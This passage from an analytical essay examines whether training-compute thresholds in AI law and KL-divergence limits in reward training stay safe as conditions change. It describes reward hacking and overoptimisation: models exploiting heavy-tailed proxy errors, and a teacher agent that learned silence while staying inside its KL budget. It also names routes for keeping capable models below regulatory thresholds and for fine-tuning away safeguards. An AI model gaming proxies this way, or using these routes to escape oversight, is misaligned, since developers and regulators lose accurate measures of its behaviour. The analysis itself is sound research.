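where $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. For a fixed capability, an increase of $\Delta b$ divides the required compute by $e^{\Delta b/k}$. The legal thresholds contain $F$ but not $b$, which makes $b$ an omitted variable of the kind that destroyed Ariane 5.

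To find $k$, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, called LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family shared a training recipe, so differences in capability within it came mainly from compute. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, and the required compute therefore fell by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

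The range around this estimate runs from 1 (no fall) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from $k$, because it is the denominator of an exponent and a small change in it has a large effect. The compute needed falls fourfold a year with the $k$ of 0.20 from LLaMA 2, and twentyfold with the 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which they could not explain, but had no strong reason to discard it.

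Across the wider literature, Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates have very different consequences for a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in required compute | What took $10^{25}$ FLOP takes, after three years | Time until a tenfold margin runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (lowest in Barnett's range) | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 25 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 15 months |
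| 60-fold (highest in Barnett's range) | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 7 months |

At the central estimate, a model matching the best of three years earlier would take less compute to train than even the $10^{23}$ FLOP in the Commission's guidelines. The highest estimate is hard to believe over three years, because such a model would then need less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the original compute. But the high estimates matter most to a cautious regulator, because a threshold based on a slow rate could miss models it was meant to catch if progress is faster.

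Averaging more benchmarks would not settle how fast the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is falling. Ho and colleagues assumed that required compute falls at the same rate at every scale, but noted that it might fall faster at $10^{25}$ FLOP than at $10^{21}$. They did not have enough data to test this in detail. Their capability score also combines many skills, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill in biology or hacking could fall at a different rate from the average.

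### Ways to stay below the threshold

The estimate of a sixfold fall leaves out distillation, an important way to produce a capable model with little additional compute. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, whose training has already used much of the compute needed. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. A rule that counts only that run could miss a distilled model. Suppose the larger model took $10^{26}$ FLOP and the smaller one $10^{24}$. The smaller model's own training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but the total is about ten times the threshold if the count includes the larger model.

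Erben and colleagues favour a broad definition of training compute, which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions. They acknowledge that the Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation" needs clarification for techniques such as distillation and model merging.

Developers can also start from an existing model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, only if the modification takes more than a third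 of the original training compute. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the modification can use up to $10^{25}$ FLOP, the same amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Computation at the time of use can raise a model's ability with no further training. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

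$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Longer reasoning before each answer can also reduce the training compute a capability requires. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ FLOP in a model that uses more computation when it runs. None of the legal thresholds Ansari compares counts the computation a model uses when it runs.

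When a model makes up for less training by computing more at inference, it needs that extra computation every time it is used. Barnett notes that if dangerous levels of ability require enough of it, only operators of large clusters will be able to reach them, and governments may already be monitoring those clusters. Better algorithms and distillation give less of this protection, because the resulting model can need little computation both to train and to run.

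### Which errors have been observed?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to select. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. The threshold has become too broad to select only the top-ranked models, though the evidence for this is observational.

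DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a capable model that falls below the threshold. According to its technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, this comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models, which is close to the Act's description of high-impact capabilities.

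DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that a model trained with less compute than the threshold can have near-frontier ability, but its benchmark scores do not establish that it could cause serious harm. The formula for the signed error implies that if the threshold stays fixed and the compute needed to cause a given harm keeps falling by a constant factor, any initial margin will eventually run out and the error will change sign. Whether this has already happened for a particular harm is conjecture, because nobody knows how much compute a model needed to cause that harm in 2023.

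### A first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker regards compute thresholds as shortsighted. In Ansari's summary of her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk also depends heavily on how people use a model after training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely, not as a measure of risk.

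Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which makes the practical case for such a filter. Compute can be measured in advance and correlates with capability. Cloud companies may be able to verify the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Large training runs are expensive, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues think other measures do worse on these criteria, but they accept that capability has become less closely linked to compute in pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

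The two sides agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but disagree about how much that matters. The answer depends on which error the threshold makes. If it catches a harmless model, the developer can present evidence to the Commission and ask to be released from the extra duties. If it misses a dangerous model, that model may never get the examination that was supposed to measure its risk. Calling a threshold a first filter is therefore a good answer to the complaint that it catches too much, but a weaker answer to Hooker, because a filter has to be conservative about the models it lets through.

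Under European law, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can consider the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools, among other criteria. This could catch a model that the threshold missed, such as DeepSeek-V3, but only after someone had noticed the model and gathered the evidence. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that prioritized reviewing the compute threshold gave lower priority to secondary legislation on systemic-risk criteria.

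### Proposals for repair

Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, so that it can be adjusted as technology changes. In a paper on hardware, Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to $10^{26}$ FLOP, and notes that the Act has no automatic formula for later changes. The European Commission has also mentioned the possibility of additional thresholds alongside the existing one.

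Frequent reviews would work fairly well for a threshold meant to select the leading models. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, an annual adjustment keeps the threshold within a factor of four of its intended level, whereas three years without adjustment would leave it off by a factor of 64. A threshold meant to catch a fixed capability is much harder to maintain. Given the published range, a regulator who wanted to be sure of still catching that capability would have to divide the threshold by 60 every year. Starting from $10^{25}$ FLOP, it would fall below $10^{23}$ in just over 13 months and cover a large number of ordinary models.

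Barnett accepts that such a threshold may eventually become unworkable, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The proposed ban on large training runs therefore comes with restrictions on research into more efficient training. These restrictions would slow the loss of the margin, but Barnett warns that they would be difficult to enforce, especially if AI systems could do the research.

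Any adjustment also depends on developers measuring and reporting their compute honestly. Erben and colleagues describe estimating training compute either from the hardware and running time or from the model's parameters and data. Regulators could compare the two estimates, protect whistleblowers and monitor large clusters for undeclared training runs. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' figures, and none has the technical means to check them independently.

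Another fix is to regulate what happens after training. Ansari examines twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the computation that models use when they run. Fifteen build on technology that major providers already use commercially. Ansari's readiness ratings rely partly on judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, gave the same rating on five and differed by one step on the other two.

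Readiness also depends on who is trying to evade the controls. The favourable ratings are for cases where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state running a model with its own considerable resources. Users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, and controls at a cloud provider do not apply to models that people run on their own computers. Distillation makes such small models more capable, so some of the models that fall below a training threshold will also escape controls on their use.

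## Does a limit on KL divergence protect against stronger optimisation?

A limit on KL divergence, like a compute threshold, can remain in place after the conditions that made it safe have changed. A limit that works for one reward model, training method and set of human comparisons may not work for another.

When developers impose the limit as a penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

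$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores half a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^5 \approx 148$.

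Besides keeping the model near the answers that the reward model learned to score, a small divergence stops training from making rare answers very common. Suppose the reference policy gives some harmful kind of answer with probability $q$, and training raises this to $p$. Whatever else changes, the divergence is at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If an outcome's probability under the reference policy, $q$, is one in a million, a KL limit of 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural) keeps its probability under the optimised policy, $p$, to at most about 0.16%. A limit of one nat allows 9.5%, and ten nats allow 76%. Any finite limit rules out answers that the reference policy never gives. These bounds are proved, but they restrict how often something happens, not how much harm it does.

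### Gold reward rises, then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used models from the GPT-3 family, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which produces a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

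Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the reference policy have a gold reward of zero. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold reward well. The curves' coefficients, $a$ and $b$, depend on the reward model and the method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d(a - bd)$ | $d(a - b\ln d)$ |
| Peak | $d = a/2b$ | $d = e^{a/b-1}$ |
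| Break-even with the reference policy | $d = a/b$ | $d = e^{a/b}$ |
| Break-even KL divided by peak KL | 4 | 7.4 |

With best-of-n, gold reward peaks where the slope, $a - 2bd$, equals zero, at $d = a/(2b)$. Its value there is $a^2/(4b)$, and it returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the optimised model is worse than the one it started from, even though its proxy score has gone up.

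Suppose a developer sets the budget exactly at the best-of-n peak and then something multiplies $b$ by $k$. The gold reward becomes

$$\frac{a}{2b}\left(a - kb\cdot\frac{a}{2b}\right) = \frac{a^2}{2b}\left(1 - \frac{k}{2}\right).$$

If $b$ doubles, the gain disappears, and if it triples, the loss is as large as the original gain. On the reinforcement learning curve, a budget set at the peak brings no gain once $b$ has grown by a factor of $a/(a-b)$. If $a$ starts at three times $b$, a 50% rise in $b$ is enough.

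The reward model's size is one factor that affects $b$. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with size and that $b$ was higher for smaller reward models. A developer who switches to a smaller reward model but keeps the old KL limit may therefore optimise past the peak. The developer couldn't detect this from the training run, because estimating $b$ requires the gold reward.

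Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The rise and fall are therefore well observed, although another AI model, not a person, judged the results in each case.

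In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the model at a smaller KL distance from the initial model but didn't raise the gold reward at that distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a limit in nats doesn't carry over from one method to the other.

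Fresh human comparisons should help more. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model at each, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gold reward of $bd\ln k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues warned that tiny but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that tiny changes can always raise a heavy-tailed proxy reward by any amount.

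They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that under the reference policy the error follows a Pareto distribution, with

$$P(X > t) = t^{-2} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1.$$

Its mean is 2, and errors above 10,000 occur once in a hundred million answers. Now let training raise that frequency to one in a thousand, without changing anything else about the distribution on either side of 10,000. The cost is

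$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0105 \text{ nats}.$$

The average error above 10,000 is 20,000, so the change adds about $0.001 \times 20{,}000 = 20$ to the mean. If the error were normally distributed, no policy within 0.0105 nats could raise its mean by more than $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0105} \approx 0.145$ standard deviations. Moving probability further into the tail achieves the same increase with even less KL divergence.

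| Threshold $t$ | $P(X>t)$ before | $P(X>t)$ after | Cost in nats | Rise in mean error | Most a normal error could rise (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 0.596 | 19.8 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 20.0 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00015 | 20.0 | 0.017 |

With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the average score can be arbitrarily high under any KL budget above zero. But if true value is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can hardly improve on it, so almost all of the higher score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The catastrophe is that optimisation achieves nothing; the proof does not show that the trained model is worse than the reference policy.

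The result also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing under a fixed penalty, which could allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Once a model reaches the cap, it can still raise its score by making rare errors more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere to stay under the cap. This argument is a conjecture based on a toy model.

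If the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises the expected true value without limit. This theorem requires independence. Suppose that $V$ follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model is exact except on answers with $V$ between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from these middling answers, so demanding ever higher scores does not push true value above 1.

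Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Scores for text written by a chat model looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A search for strings that Starling rated highly found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing that string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

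The observed rewards looked light-tailed, but the search covered very few of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings of the length tested. The result is also puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

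Bounding the reward removes the problem of heavy tails. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can raise the average score by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is about 0.07 when $K$ is 0.0105. But a bounded reward can misrepresent what people want. If a share-trading agent's reward treated huge and moderate losses alike, the agent would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

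### Staying close to an imitation

The other weak point is the reference policy. Developers have some reason to trust the behaviour of the people who wrote the training text, but a language model trained on that text only approximates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* whether a policy that stays close to this approximation also stays close to the people.

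A limit on KL divergence does not necessarily protect against stronger optimisation, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A trained policy can be close to an imitation of people, and the imitation close to the people, while the policy is far from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitation takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The divergence of the people from the imitation is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. A trained policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes does something they never do.

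Better imitation does not remove the gap. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of human behaviour and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. Any explanation that fits the data has an amended version with an extra clause, which predicts that once some event $E$ happens, the human will do whatever maximises the reward. If $E$ has never happened, the original and amended explanations have made identical predictions, so the existing data cannot separate them. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the amended explanations together keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

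When $E$ happens, an agent can start following the clause. Its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is then at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats. For a 20-bit clause, the bound is 13.9 nats. Simple events and simple goals need only short clauses, so a simple reward-maximising strategy can have a low KL divergence from the imitator even if no human would ever adopt it.

More training data makes the imitator better in familiar situations, but there are always events that have not happened yet. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The safe KL budget grows just as slowly. The proof applies to an imitator that no real computer can run. Its relevance to safety also depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent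 is clever enough to obtain it.

To test part of the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent was designed so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

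The agents learned to say nothing as the teacher, which tends to make the student silent too. The sentiment model scores the student's silence as neutral, a safe 0.5 out of 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget early on to establish the pattern, and staying silent after that used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

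Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model. When the conversations were made longer with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token fell. An agent can therefore change its strategy completely while its average divergence per token stays low.

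The experiment confirmed that reward training can amplify simple behaviour in an imitative model while keeping KL divergence small. The model, acting as a teacher, became rude but not dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising strategies are simple in general.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it, and queries a human with the remaining probability. If one explanation assigns two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1 and queries a human 30% of the time. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates the chance that people would take an action, so any policy within $K$ nats of the imitator is also within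 $K$ nats of the people. This restores the guarantee, and the queries become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computation.

### How the budget depends on data and model size

Even a budget that suits one reward model has to change when the developer collects more human comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, then

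$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term limits how far the policy can select better answers. The second reflects the limited information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, increasing $K$ further does not raise the bound on the gain, so the budget should grow roughly with the logarithm of $M$.

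Ten times as many comparisons therefore support about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more nats. In best-of-n sampling, 2.3 more nats corresponds to ten times as many answers, so searching through ten times as many answers requires ten times as much data. The supported increase may be smaller, because in the procedure that Aouad and colleagues use to prove that such gains are achievable, the budget can grow only half as fast, by about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

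Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The pattern held when simulated noise flipped about a third of the preference labels.

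This supports the rule for the height of the peak more directly than the rule for the budget. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL very differently, so 2.3 nats is a guide to how slowly the budget should grow rather than a setting to copy. The bound proves that the possible gain stops growing, but it does not show where harm begins. The evidence that gold reward falls comes from experiments.

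There is less evidence on the size of the language model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. With a KL penalty, training remained stable, but the largest model reached only a small KL. These findings are compatible, because the KL at which gold reward peaks can differ from the KL that training reaches. A KL limit based on how far a small model usually moves could therefore be too loose to ever constrain a larger one.

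Çağatan and Akgün also replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which needs no reference policy. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the bonus overoptimised and failed to beat the starting model, even at learning rates at least ten times lower than the one that worked with the KL penalty. They ran each setting only once, so differences between model sizes may be partly due to chance.

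A reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to its budget. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that give their verdicts as text, and used them to train other models to write stories. Reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with direct-answer reward models wrote better stories, according to a larger gold judge.

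With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. With a direct judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. Training pulled the writer towards the reference policy throughout, but this evidently did not prevent the decline. Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

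### A different measure of distance

KL divergence does little to discourage a policy from making very rare answers much more common, as the Pareto example shows. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{P}{Q} - 1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Across the three rows of the Pareto table, the KL divergence falls from 0.596 nats to 0.00015, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100.

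Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation $r$ of 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a chi-squared divergence of 1.44 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss. The theorem requires finite variances, which the Pareto example lacks. A developer must also know $r$, even though nobody can observe the true reward.

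Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing how often two policies reach each situation, whereas ordinary KL penalties compare the actions the policies take in the same situation. They do this because small differences in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

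In that simulation, the reference policy scored −72.6 on true reward and unrestricted training scored −599. The best KL penalty on actions reached −73.4, which is no improvement on the reference policy, while the best chi-squared penalty on situations and actions reached −47.6. A penalty on actions also did not produce a clear improvement in a simulation of pandemic policy. For each method, these results use the penalty strength that scored best on true reward, which a developer would not be able to see.

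For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. That choice made a small difference, with the score rising from 16.37 to 16.94 with chi-squared and to 16.81 with KL. The benefit should be larger for agents that act over many steps.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Its original objective includes a KL penalty, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Some later work drops the penalty as needlessly conservative.

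*DAPO* (2025), an influential training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. This weakens the original case for a KL limit, since there is no learned score to exploit. The rule is a better proxy than a learned reward model, but it is still imperfect because it does not check whether the reasoning was sound.

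Use of the KL penalty now varies with the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the penalty differs between domains, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. The same model learned general tasks from a generative reward model, so the older concern about exploitable scores still applies there. Among smaller projects in 2026, *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, keeps a penalty expressly to prevent overoptimisation, while *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sets its weight to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the reference model would not fit in the memory of the project's two chips.

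Some developers keep a KL term for reasons that have little to do with safety margins. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without the term when rewards were sparse. That term measured distance from a recent version of the policy, so it limited how fast the policy could change but not how far it could move in total.

A KL penalty does not guarantee that training will help. *Where to Look* (2026) reports on a model that had to move through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with a penalty strength of 0.05, and 9.4% with a strength of 0.01. The stronger penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it, and the comparison does not isolate the decline's cause.

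## What happens when a simple reward model is used outside its training data?

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a language model from its starting point, but it does not make the reward model more accurate on the answers the trained model gives. That accuracy depends on how the reward model extends the pattern in its training data to answers unlike those it was trained on. The simplest extension is a straight line, and researchers use "linearised" for two kinds of straight-line extension.

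A reward can be **linear in its features**. It is then a weighted sum,

$$r(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \theta_n\phi_n(x),$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is a property of the answer, such as its length, and developers fit the weights $\theta_i$ to human comparisons. Theorists like this form because they can prove things about it, as in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). It is also close to practice, since the last step of a neural reward model is usually a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network has computed.

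A network can also be **linear in its weights**, meaning that engineers approximate it to first order around its trained weights $w_0$:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Engineers often estimate uncertainty by treating the score as linear in the weights, though it can still curve as the answer $x$ changes. They then calculate how much the score would move if the weights were slightly different. Take a network with one weight, $\tanh(wx)$, trained to $w=1$ with a standard deviation of 0.3. The approximation gives the score a standard deviation of 0.13 at $x=1$ but only 0.0003 at $x=5$, where the curve is almost flat. If the training data stopped at $x=1$, the estimated uncertainty would be tiny at $x=5$ even though there was no data there. Lowering $w$ by two standard deviations changes the score at $x=5$ by 0.036, about 66 times as much as the approximation predicts.

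### A line with no maximum

Suppose the true value of an answer is $10x - x^2$, where $x$ is the amount of detail in it. More detail raises the value up to $x=5$ and lowers it after that. A developer measures the value at $x=1$ and $x=3$ and fits the line $6x+3$.

| Detail, $x$ | Line | True value | Signed error (true minus estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | +1 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
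| 5 | 33 | 25 | −8 |
| 7 | 45 | 21 | −24 |
| 10 | 63 | 0 | −63 |

The line underestimates the reward between the two measurements and overestimates it outside them, as does any line through two points on a concave curve. Because the line has no maximum, an optimiser will keep adding detail until something else stops it.

The estimate stops being conservative at $x=3$, but the true value keeps rising until $x=5$ and falls below its $x=3$ level only after $x=7$. A developer who checked the result at $x=4$ would find that the true value had risen from 21 to 24, which would look like success even though the estimate of 27 was already too high.

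### Leaving out something people value

The line at least took detail into account, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit a valuable feature altogether. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and the proxy rises with only some of them. The important assumption is that every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, so once the supply is fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level, because any resources left in it could have been used to raise the proxy.

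One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and none can fall below zero, so the total starts at 18. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

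Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the attribute may not be able to fall that far. If the recommender had started with a total of 10, ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement. The requirement about moving in any direction also excludes every measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get.

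Neth proposes a better condition: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If both parts hold, fully optimising the proxy must end in a loss. The recommender meets this condition because the highest possible total with well-being at zero is 17.3, less than the initial 18. However, the theorem does not show how soon the loss will come.

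Small gains in the proxy are guaranteed to be real gains if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource and the optimiser wastes nothing. For the recommender, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, and then the designer has to change the proxy. Neth points out that choosing attributes this way requires measuring what the proxy was supposed to save the designer from measuring.

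A proxy can fail even when it includes every attribute people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

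A proxy reward can also fail because of a single wrong score. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The proxy agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be right about all but one and still lead an optimiser to the worst setting. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

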